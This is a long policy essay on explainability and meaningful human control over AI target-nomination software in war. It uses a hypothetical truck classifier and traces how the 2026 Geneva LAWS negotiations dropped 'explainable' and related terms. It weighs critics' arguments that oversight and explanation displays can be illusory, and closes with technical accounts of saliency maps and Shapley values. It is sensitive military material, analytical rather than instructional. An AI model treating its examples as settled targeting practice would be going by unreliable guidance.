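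*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that can select targets and direct force without further human intervention. On a strict reading, this would exclude a classifier if a reviewer must accept each target it nominates. Elsewhere CSIS refers more broadly to any agent within the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include such a classifier.

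A proposal in Congress would address the gap more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. The lawmakers are concerned about, among other things, the use of AI to generate target lists. If the extension applied the existing interface rules to such software, headquarters reviewers would be entitled to a screen they could understand, but not to reasons for each nomination.

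### The rewrite of the American directive

The January 2023 text was still current in the summer of 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending and argued that the directive needed tighter definitions but not an overhaul. A newer version may since have taken effect.

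The update has to fit the memorandum's policy that military AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum does not mention explainability. People can monitor and correct a system without knowing the reasons for its outputs, but a correction made after a strike on a flour truck can only protect other trucks.

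The memorandum does keep other parts of the middle position. It gives officials 120 days to create an AI curriculum that covers capabilities and limitations and to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation. It does not require the department to weaken the rules on interfaces or human judgment. However, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that an earlier order required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints.

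### No agreed measure of "adequate"

Suppose two armies buy the same classifier. One gives its reviewers a two-day course and a written exam on the software's known weaknesses, and nearly all of them pass. The other runs a trial in which a tenth of the nominations are wrong, and its reviewers reject six out of ten of the wrong ones. Both armies could report that their reviewers understand the system adequately, and an outsider would have no grounds to contradict them under either the wording proposed in Geneva or the American, British and NATO principles.

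Supporters can reply that the law of war already depends on terms of this kind. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty sets a number for either, because circumstances vary too much. How much an operator needs to understand also varies with circumstances. Someone who reviews missile tracks over an empty sea probably needs to know less about her software than someone who reviews trucks in a farming district.

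That reply justifies a flexible threshold, but not the absence of a measurement. A trial can measure how often reviewers accept wrong nominations, even though no experiment can settle whether civilian harm was excessive, which is partly a question of value. States could require the trial and still let each armed force argue about what result is good enough for a given mission. None of the states that asked for the qualifier proposed such a trial when states discussed it in the two September meetings.

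Without a required measurement, the organisation that wants to use the system also decides whether its people understand it. The American reviews end with senior officials of the same department, and the memorandum instructs that department to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. CSIS describes commercial tools that let the "mission owner" define and measure good performance before deployment. But if the owner measured only how quickly reviewers process nominations, a reviewer who accepted everything would score well.

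Even a demanding exam would measure only part of what matters, because knowledge of a system does not guarantee good decisions with it. The reviewer might be able to list every known weakness of the classifier and explain automation bias, and still accept the flour truck as a target when she has fifteen seconds to decide.

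## The view that explainability is not a legal requirement, and how it left the Geneva text

Other governments wanted to delete the words that France and Australia had asked to qualify. Some argued that IHL imposes no duty to use explainable systems, and others objected that "explainable" had no agreed meaning. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 2 September 2026, the Philippines saw a divide between states that think IHL is enough to govern LAWS and states that want further safeguards. The first group prevailed on explainability, and the report that the GGE on LAWS adopted that week contains neither the word nor the three terms that had appeared beside it.

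### The American objection

The disputed paragraph began with the general aim that people should understand what LAWS can and cannot do and what effects to anticipate. It then listed three measures: testing, training, and a demand that systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

The United States objected to the general aim as well as to the terms. Its delegate said that "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because IHL has no such norm. On this view, the legal test is how people conduct attacks. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous version of the truck classifier over a stretch of desert that civilians left months ago, with good grounds to believe that every vehicle there is military. Her attack may well comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, even if nobody can explain how the classifier recognises a truck.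 An abstract duty to understand could put her in breach even though she had endangered no civilian. In a farming district her ignorance would matter a great deal, but existing law already covers that case, since she could not take the required precautions.

The United States proposed saying instead that states should ensure that the capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood and used in compliance with the IHL rules on attack", through testing that assesses reliability. This wording left out training, which the United States thought other paragraphs covered, and kept only reliability from the four terms. The United States said it was open to some of the other three if someone explained how each related to distinction, proportionality or precautions.

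The objection was to an international norm rather than to explainability itself, since the Pentagon's own directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can explain. Washington can rewrite or waive that directive on its own, but it could not do the same with a text agreed by 128 states.

Israel went further and challenged whether the law requires a weapon's effects to be foreseeable. Another paragraph prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects people could not anticipate and limit, and Israel wanted to delete "anticipate". It argued that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected civilian harm, using the information reasonably available before the attack, but does not make foreseeable effects a separate condition for using a weapon, because unexpected things often happen in battle. This is persuasive for single mishaps, since a commander who planned carefully does not break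 the law because a bus unexpectedly turned a corner. The argument is much weaker for a weapon whose effects nobody can estimate, because the commander would have nothing on which to base a reasonable assessment.

### Words without an agreed meaning

Russia said it still did not understand exactly what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to help define the terms, but would not accept a text that merely mentioned them. The United Arab Emirates also said the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition, and did not want them to become absolute requirements. Its own test was whether people operate a system in a well-understood and predictable way, so that those in charge can make informed decisions.

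India could work with "predictable" and "reliable" from the list, because human judgement has to ensure that a weapon performs consistently with the effects people anticipate. It had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which are not terms of IHL, and it did not know what they would mean for weapon design.

States used "traceable" in different senses, which suggests that the complaint about meaning had some basis. Pakistan and Brazil connected the word with holding people accountable, while the United Kingdom used it for reconstructing a system's data and logic. India rejected the term but proposed that states ensure "proper tracing and record keeping of the weapon system" so that terrorists could not acquire it, which means tracking the physical weapon. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, the United Kingdom also conceded that "predictable", "explainable"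 and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely and they appear in many national and multilateral statements.

Nottingham University answered the next day by proposing to define explainability as understanding the inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance of LAWS under foreseeable conditions of use. This definition would not require anyone to know the reason for any particular output, so the term would add little to the paragraph's general aim of understanding. It would add much more if a system had to give reasons for each target it selects, but France, which supported the term, had already warned that total explainability might not always be possible.

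China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" out of respect for each country's jurisdiction and military circumstances. Turkey would keep the terms if the text did not imply an absolute standard, but it worried about the legal weight of the whole document and proposed a clause stating that the elements do not "create, alter, or expand rights and obligations of states". The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, was wary of adding such a clause as well as softening the verbs, which he compared to wearing both belt and braces.

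### Explanations for engineers, teamwork for soldiers

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood reached a similar conclusion without relying on treaty law. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI to explain. Most military systems that do contain AI use fairly simple forms, which engineers can explain without much trouble. For systems that are opaque even to experts, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the people who design them and look for faults, while soldiers need predictable behaviour and close teamwork with the machine.

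In the truck case, an engineer who learns that the classifier reacts to tarpaulins can collect new pictures and retrain it, but the reviewer can't do that during her shift. She may gain more from earlier exercises in which she reviewed several hundred nominations and then learned which were wrong, because they taught her that the classifier does well on main roads and badly near farms.

Wood does not oppose explainable AI in the armed forces, but he warns against overrating it, partly because people may expect fewer mistakes from a system that can explain itself. His division of labour suits autonomous weapons better than decision support, where a reviewer has to look for the fault in an individual nomination before anyone acts on it, and so does some of the troubleshooting herself. His point about simple systems is also weaker wherever armed forces replace them with large neural networks.

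### Foreseeable effects and new conditions

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security answered the legal objection in a joint statement. They conceded that no IHL treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality make little sense unless people can foresee the effects of an attack. The ICRC and Pakistan had defended the terms on similar grounds. Switzerland later asked how a state could comply with IHL, for instance when assessing collateral damage, if it could not predict what its system would do.

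This is a good answer for predictability but not for explainability, because trials can sometimes make even an opaque system's effects foreseeable. India draws the same distinction in dividing the list.

Much then depends on the tests, because a system that performs well under one set of conditions may not do so under another. Suppose testers try the truck classifier in spring, when few farmers are on the road, and find that it rarely errs. At harvest time covered farm trucks fill the same roads, and the commander can infer very little from the spring error rate. Mexico argued that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat, given the limits of these systems and their potential biases. Ireland thought purely virtual simulations insufficient. Utrecht University objected to the chair's deletion of "variable" before "environments", because states could then test a weapon in a narrow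 range of settings unlike those in which they would use it.

Opponents of explainability had less difficulty with this demand. Russia itself proposed "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments" on 3 September, and India supported the ICRC's wording that simulations should represent the expected environment as far as feasible. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only where necessary, because other methods might establish how a weapon would perform. But testers can only try the conditions they think of, so the ICRC's worry about an enemy that changes its behaviour remains.

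### Keeping the substance without the words

Utrecht University and its partner proposed to rely on other paragraphs instead of the list of terms, since these already carried most of the substance:

- The prohibition on LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate covered predictability.
- The provisions on stable performance, testing and biased datasets covered reliability.
- The aim that people understand a weapon's expected use and effects covered explainability, as did a later paragraph on its capabilities and limitations.
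- Traceability had the least support elsewhere, so they wanted their proposed duty to keep logs in the paragraph on investigating incidents.

This approach would remove the undefined labels that opponents objected to while keeping the corresponding duties that supporters wanted. However, it depended on the other paragraphs staying the same, and several of them changed over the next two days.

### From the rolling text to the September draft

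None of the four terms appeared in the GGE on LAWS's rolling text of 18 December 2025, the version in place at the start of the year. Under that version, states should test LAWS, including through realistic simulations, and give guidance, training and instructions to operators and the responsible chain of command, to ensure that the systems' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". States should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

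A separate list in the December text covered responsibility and accountability. Under it, states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", guidance consistent with IHL, and training in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do. The phrase about interfaces is the document's only reference to what an operator sees on a screen. Like the Pentagon's interface rules, it would permit an explanation display but not require one.

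The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists the versions that followed: another rolling text on 5 June, a draft final report on 7 July and a revised draft on 3 September. The terms were back by the July draft. In August the chair proposed making the paragraph more demanding by removing "adequately" and extending predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects. On 2 September France and Stop Killer Robots welcomed the terms' return.

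On 2 September the chair asked delegates to look for a compromise on the terms and not to get stuck on whether to delete them. Most delegations that spoke about them that day wanted to keep them in some form, including Austria, Belgium, Chile and Armenia. South Korea suggested moving them to a separate paragraph with a weaker verb. But the CCW works by consensus, so a majority could not settle the matter. At the end of the morning the chair referred to the terms as "the abilities" and admitted that they needed more work.

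### "Explainable" goes first

The revised draft arrived the next morning, and its general aim was now that people can understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that understanding itself is hard to ensure, but that states can ensure that something "can be understood". The American proposal had used the same phrase a day earlier.

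The new wording requires the weapon to be understandable, whereas the December wording required its users to understand it. Suppose an army issues a clear manual on its weapon's weaknesses and no commander reads it. Under the December wording, the army has not met the requirement, because its commanders do not understand the weapon. Under the new wording, it can reply that they could have understood it.

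The list of terms no longer included "explainable", though it still included "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the removal, and Stop Killer Robots saw no reason for it. Peru added that it would want the word restored if delegates were going to discuss further deletions.

The United States wanted to delete more of the text, preferably the entire list. Israel agreed and singled out "traceable" as unclear. Turkey noticed that "adequately" had returned but now qualified only "reliable", so predictability again looked absolute. Pakistan replied that it did not seek absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier, but could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability. The chair assumed that nobody had "a magic solution" and set the paragraph aside.

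Other provisions that bear on human control were also changing:

- **Automation bias.** The new draft told states to mitigate it "as feasible". The United Kingdom and Switzerland feared that this would weaken the measure. Delegates dropped the phrase and did not restore "as much as possible", which the United States disliked. The Americans still wanted the paragraph to state its connection with IHL, and the chair put it aside.
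- **Responsibility measures.** Russia asked to replace "should" with "are encouraged to" in the paragraph that had contained the December list of interfaces, guidance and training. India agreed, while Switzerland, Ireland and Sweden resisted.
- **Investigations.** The paragraph on incidents had lost its words about investigation, reporting and action. The United Kingdom remarked that the sentence no longer made clear what the internal mechanisms were for. Utrecht University had wanted to put the duty to keep logs in this paragraph.
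- **Human control.** Nottingham University objected that the word "human" no longer stood before "control" in two places. Sri Lanka objected to another "as feasible", which in its view made control over the weapon a matter of operational preference.

### The night of 4 September

On Friday evening, before the adoption, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that each "must" binds a state only as far as its existing obligations do. The United Nations transcript also records Turkey's view that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. That reading would limit any later attempt to use the report to open a system to outside inspection.

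The chair then suspended the meeting and stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets negotiators treat the last scheduled day as unfinished after midnight. He therefore dates the adoption to 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that all 128 parties to the treaty had agreed.

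Delegates also removed the other three terms at some point between Thursday afternoon's reading and the adoption, a period in which they did much of their bargaining in informal meetings. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

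### What the adopted report keeps

The chair presented the result to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties would decide what to do next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a speech-recognition transcript, records him saying that the report's risk-reduction measures share one underlying requirement, that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects. The table compares this with the earlier versions.

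| Version | Understanding | The four terms | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood" | None | Prevent and mitigate "as much as possible" |
| Draft discussed on 2 September 2026 | The same aim | Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable | The same |
| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | They "can be understood" | Reliable, predictable, traceable | "As feasible", which delegates then dropped |
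| Adopted report, as the chair and Human Rights Watch describe it | Use and anticipated effects "can be understood" | None | Not mentioned |

The report is weaker than the December text on understanding, because under the report it is enough that people could understand the weapon. The chair called this a requirement, but Thursday's draft used "should". He did not mention capabilities and limitations, which the December text had put first.

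It is less clear what happened to the provisions on interfaces, training and automation bias. Earlier drafts had placed them under measures to reduce risk and measures on responsibility and accountability. The chair mentioned both kinds of measures but did not list them. Human Rights Watch does not count the provisions among the losses. They probably survived in some form, though the wording may be weaker, since delegates were still arguing about the verbs on Thursday.

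Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removes references to design and development. If Wood is right that explanations mainly serve engineers, this may matter as much as removing the word "explainable", because those are the stages when engineers could use explanations.

Utrecht University hoped that other paragraphs would preserve the substance of explainability, predictability and traceability, but they did so only in part. Some of explainability remains in the words "can be understood", and some of predictability in the reference to anticipated effects. Traceability was the least preserved, since the word is gone and the paragraph that might have held the duty to keep logs had already lost its reference to investigation by Thursday.

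### The November mandate

The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Human Rights Watch reports that by September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 parties to the treaty, a majority of its members. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria told the preparatory committee that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

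Austria had urged the parties to adopt a mandate in November to negotiate a protocol, but the conference did not go that far. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

Explainability could still return if the parties build on the elements. Ireland argued on 2 September that the concepts should stay in the text so that later negotiators could take them up. The next day, it regretted the loss of a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring LAWS, but said that the elements were not exhaustive and that states could introduce this matter later, as they could many other concepts. Supporters of explainability would have to persuade the governments that objected in September, and define the term so that it adds something to "can be understood" without requiring reasons that engineers cannot give.

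## The view that explanations can make control look real when it is not

The governments that opposed the word "explainable" in Geneva objected mainly on legal and definitional grounds. Other critics, most of them academics, want people to keep real control over lethal force but doubt that explanations will ensure it. They worry that a review can look careful to the reviewer, investigators and the public even when the software has in effect made the decision. Few of them write specifically about explanation displays, so some of their arguments require further reasoning to apply to these displays.

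Sceptics make two claims that are easy to confuse. The stronger is that no display could support human control over targeting, and the weaker is that a display does not secure control by itself. An army that believed the stronger claim would have no reason to buy displays, but if it believed only the weaker one, it would just need to attend to the rest of the review as well.

### Checking a finished case

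An analyst who notices the covered truck on the drone video herself has to ask what it is, and a farm vehicle is one possible answer. The reviewer is instead given the conclusion "military vehicle" and three reasons for it, so she has to look for a fault in an argument that is already complete. All three reasons may be true, but nothing on the screen prompts her to ask what else might explain them, such as a flour delivery along a road that the army also uses.

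Schwarz develops this worry into a general theory in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She argues that people and software form a single system, in which the software influences what operators notice and how they reason. She therefore rejects the common view that weapons are neutral tools. Designers give operators an interface to opaque software, and the faster and more complex the software, the more scope the interface has to steer their attention. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aims to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can by hand. ATLAS leaves the operator to judge whether an object is hostile, but supplies the list of "objects of interest" from which the operator chooses. By Schwarz's reasoning, a heat map would steer the operator further.

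In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) calls a similar sharing of choices "distributed agency". She places it on a spectrum, with more room for the human at one end and for the machine at the other.

Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, accepts software that only presents information, because people can still work out which objects are lawful targets. She objects to software that generates target profiles. Such software selects features by correlation, whether or not they matter in law, and delivers a result that is ready for attack. Her example is a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities and loses legal protection only while doing so. Judging his status requires knowing what he is doing at that moment, which a profile may not contain. In the truck's case, a map of its stops with the times would be information, while "military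 vehicle, 91%" is a profile. An explanation display can contain both. The heat map supports the label, but a dated list of inputs gives the reviewer back some of the information.

However, an unexplained nomination also frames the reviewer's judgement. If the designers removed the heat map and the three reasons, she would still see the label and the score, but would have less to check. With the reasons, she might recognise that the stop at the store comes from a report her own staff have since withdrawn. The framing argument is therefore mainly an objection to nominations. To make it an objection to explanations, sceptics would need experiments showing that a wrong conclusion is more persuasive with reasons than without them.

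Human advisers also frame decisions, and Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey* that commanders may rely too much on intelligence officers as well. Their main reply to the sceptics is that a person using decision support can still choose not to fire. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. An autonomous weapon removes that choice, and they object to it for this reason even if it follows the law better than soldiers do. A person using decision support may feel pressure to defer to the software, but soldiers also act under pressure from peers and superiors, and courts still hold them criminally responsible. Shany and Shereshevsky consider how far people defer to such software an open empirical question.

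This establishes that the reviewer can refuse, but many people mean more than that by control. Article 36's operator with the fire button can also refuse, but has no control. Shany and Shereshevsky leave open whether people can adequately verify the software's output. Their argument addresses the fear that humans no longer decide, but not Villar's concern that people cannot assess whether an attack is lawful.

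### Faithful or understandable

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise the explanations themselves in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. Explainable AI is a research field that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped establish with a programme in 2016. Its main aim was to calibrate users' trust. Afroogh and colleagues deny that explanations achieve this. Their evidence includes studies in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

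They trace the failure to a paradox. An explanation faithful to a large neural network is too complicated for its users, while one that users can follow leaves out or distorts what the network did. The simpler explanation gives users a false sense of understanding. The truck's reviewer, for instance, would believe she knew why the classifier had picked the truck, even if it had done so because of the tarpaulin.

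The criticism is narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only explanations that a separate method produces afterwards for the users of an opaque model. It excludes models simple enough to understand directly, and Afroogh and colleagues accept that engineers can use explanation tools to find faults. Part of the paradox follows from their definitions, since they would no longer call a model opaque if someone had a completely faithful and understandable explanation of it. The paradox also does not apply to every part of a display. A list showing that the drone image is forty seconds old and the report on the store is an hour old can be accurate and easy to read, because it describes the inputs rather than the network's reasoning.

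Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify and certify systems, in place of explanations for users. They compare this with the painkiller acetaminophen. Clinical trials showed that it works, and people have taken it safely for decades, although scientists do not completely understand how it works. The comparison is weaker in war because armies try to deceive classifiers, whereas patients do not try to defeat a drug. The reviewer also could not tell from a certificate, any more than from a confidence score, whether the system had made a mistake about this truck.

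### The moral crumple zone

After a wrongful strike, people may blame the reviewer for a failure she had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the technology's standing. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

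One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

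Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. The rules do not cover the interaction between pilot and machine, so only the pilot can be blamed when it fails.

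An explanation display could create the same trap. If an army considers its system to have worked once the reviewer has seen the reasons, a strike on the flour truck is her mistake by definition. The log would record that the reasons appeared at 14:02:10 and that she accepted the nomination at 14:02:25. A prosecutor could argue that she knew what the system relied on and approved the attack anyway, whereas without the display she could at least answer that nobody had told her.

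Records can also protect operators. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians repeated the treatment because the machine indicated that no dose had gone through. Elish concedes that no moral crumple zone formed here. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, by which time investigators had found a software error and blamed the manufacturer.

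Whether a record protects the reviewer depends largely on what is in it. A log of only the explanation and her click implicates her alone. If it also shows the forty nominations in her queue, the ten minutes she had for them and the classifier's known trouble with farm trucks, it implicates the commander and the engineers too. It also matters when this information becomes public. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the public soon saw video of the safety driver looking down just before the impact, and the press began to treat her as the cause. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking had been switched off.

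The comparison with the Therac-25 also has a limit. In Elish's account, the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who reported pain. A reviewer with a display appears to have had a way of knowing, even if she could not have learned about the flour from fifteen seconds with a heat map. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability, so her cases do not establish that a court would convict the reviewer, but they do give an army reason to decide in advance what its logs should contain.

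### How an oversight rule can license a bad system

Displays can also affect whether officials adopt a system in the first place. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents on the use of algorithms in government, for example in courts and welfare offices. By human oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. The truck's reviewer is in the same position. His argument runs as follows:

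1. Officials know that an algorithm makes errors or cannot take account of individual circumstances.
2. They permit it on condition that a person oversees its outputs.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform this oversight.
4. The condition therefore quiets the objections to the algorithm while the errors remain.

Green calls the result a regulatory loophole. It gives a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies push responsibility onto junior staff, who become what Elish calls a crumple zone. He also points out that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Even so, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as the default safeguard in current American proposals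 for AI in government.

A rule requiring explanations could have the same effect. If critics complained that the truck classifier often mistook farm vehicles for army transports, a ministry could reply that reviewers see the reasons for every nomination. The rule would make the classifier easier to defend without making it more accurate.

Villar makes a version of this argument about targeting. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its language models be used in fully autonomous weapons, and she thinks this refusal implies that human approval is the central safeguard. The public distrusts autonomous weapons because it doubts that they can take due care to spare civilians. Having a person approve each target reassures the public, but Villar considers the resulting legitimacy "illusory" if that person cannot judge the target's legal status. She also believes that armed forces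 adopt decision support partly to win this public acceptance, but she offers little evidence for this, and the wish to act faster seems a sufficient motive.

A lower standard can also take hold without anyone intending it. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that states have shaped the meaning of human control over decades through the systems they build and use. Besides air defence and decision support, she examines loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, then strike it and explode. The anti-personnel models in her study can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the exact target is unclear at launch. Most manufacturers still describe their products as having a human in or on the loop. Bode concludes that states have come to treat a reduced form of control as "appropriate".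 This should concern the governments that wanted flexible wording in Geneva, because if reviewers routinely approve nominations after a glance at a heat map, "context-appropriate" control may come to mean that kind of approval.

Poor oversight may be a reason to improve it rather than remove it. Without the reviewer, the truck software and its weapon would become a LAWS, which few of these critics would prefer. Green would keep human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts. He thinks the agency should not use an untrustworthy or unsuitable algorithm even with oversight. An army could follow most of this procedure, but publishing a classifier's weaknesses would help an enemy exploit them, so approval might have to come from a parliamentary committee that meets in private.

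Bode first recommends that states specify what each person involved in control should achieve. She lists several possible goals, including correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency and deliberately slowing decisions. Specifying the goal would help a buyer judge a display, since a list of reasons may help a reviewer correct an error but will not slow decisions unless commanders give the reviewer time to read it.

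### Who holds the strong claim

Schwarz comes closest to this view. She writes of the "(im)possibility" of human control, and her argument would apply to any interface, because every interface directs attention somewhere. Even so, she mostly describes limits that hamper moral agency and does not show that they always defeat it. Afroogh and colleagues hold a strong view of one kind of explanation, but they write about trust, and they think people can use opaque systems responsibly after verification.

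Villar's stated thesis is the weak claim that a human in the loop is not enough by itself. She goes much further when discussing systems that generate target profiles, for which she calls due care "unfeasible". Green and Bode hold versions of the weak claim, since both want to repair human oversight. Hattab (2026), in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the main challenge is to preserve people's causal control over outcomes rather than their trust. This argument assumes that such control is possible. Elish takes neither side, because her subject is who gets the blame.

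The strong claim is hard to defend. If even one reviewer rejects the flour truck because a dated list of inputs shows that a report was withdrawn, a display has supported her judgment. The weak claim is much better founded, but few supporters of explainability would dispute it. The ICRC already asks for training, independent sources and time to deliberate alongside an explainable interface. The main disagreement is over an intermediate claim that giving reasons can make a hurried review worse than the same review without them. Arguments about framing, blame and legitimacy make this claim plausible but cannot establish it.

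## Whether a display answers the questions a reviewer must decide

Supporters and sceptics disagree first about what an explanation display contains. A display that helped the reviewer work out what the truck is, and who might die if it explodes, would support her judgment even when she is in a hurry. One that mostly described the software could use up her fifteen seconds and leave her knowing little more about the truck. How much she can learn from each kind of display depends on how the software produces it.

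### Heat maps

A classifier gives an image a score for every type of object on its list, such as "army transport" or "bus". For the simplest heat map, the software calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the highest score. If S(x) is that score for image x, the map shows the gradient, ∂S/∂x, and the pixels with the largest values appear brightest.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several refinements of this method. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, such as a black one, turns it step by step into the real image and adds up the gradients along the way. This picks up pixels that helped raise the score but no longer affect it near its maximum. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late stage of the network, where each value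 stands for a patch of the image, so it produces broad blobs like the one over the truck's cargo bed.

None of these methods shows whether the colours over the cargo bed result from the shape of the cover, the shade of the tarpaulin or a shadow.

### Weighted factors, with a worked example

Many lists of weighted factors use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the factors are the players and the classifier's score is the winnings. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, give the formula for the share of factor i:

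φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the full set of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the classifier's score when the software keeps the factors in S and replaces the rest with neutral values, so the second bracket is the amount i adds to the score when it joins S. The first bracket weights this amount by the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. A factor's share is therefore the average amount it adds over every order in which the software could add the factors one at a time.

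Suppose the truck scores 10 with none of its three factors. It scores 40 with only the outline, 22 with only the stop at the store, and 16 with only the nearby military vehicles. It scores 76 with the outline and the stop, 52 with the outline and the vehicles, 34 with the stop and the vehicles, and 91 with all three.

| Order of adding | Outline adds | Stop adds | Vehicles add |
|---|---|---|---|
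| Outline, stop, vehicles | 30 | 36 | 15 |
| Outline, vehicles, stop | 30 | 39 | 12 |
| Stop, outline, vehicles | 54 | 12 | 15 |
| Stop, vehicles, outline | 57 | 12 | 12 |
| Vehicles, outline, stop | 36 | 39 | 6 |
| Vehicles, stop, outline | 57 | 18 | 6 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **44** | **26** | **11** |

The three values add up to 81, the difference between 91 and the starting score of 10. The reviewer would see that the stop contributed 26 points, but not that it adds only 12 by itself and 36 once the software has counted the outline.

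The values also depend on what counts as neutral. Engineers could reasonably replace the stop at the store with no stop or with a stop at a market, and the two choices could produce different lists for the same truck. When Li and colleagues worked with radar images, the total they had to divide varied with the replacement they chose, so they reported percentages.

### Counterfactuals, past cases, scores and rationales

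To produce a counterfactual, the software searches for a small change to the input that would reverse the output. If the threshold for a nomination is 70, the software would still nominate the truck without the nearby vehicles, with a score of 76, but not without the stop, which lowers the score to 52.

Counterfactuals are harder to produce for images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that any image with a different classification would technically qualify, so the quality of the explanation depends on how close the new image is to the original. But *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that people may not be able to see or make sense of the smallest change. If altering a few pixels in the tarpaulin changes the label from "army transport" to "farm truck", the reviewer learns that the classifier is fragile but not what the truck is.

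To find similar past cases, the network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and the software retrieves the stored images with the closest lists. Two images may have close lists because the trucks look alike or because the roads do. If the archive holds only army transports, all four images retrieved for the truck will show army transports, even if the truck is not one.

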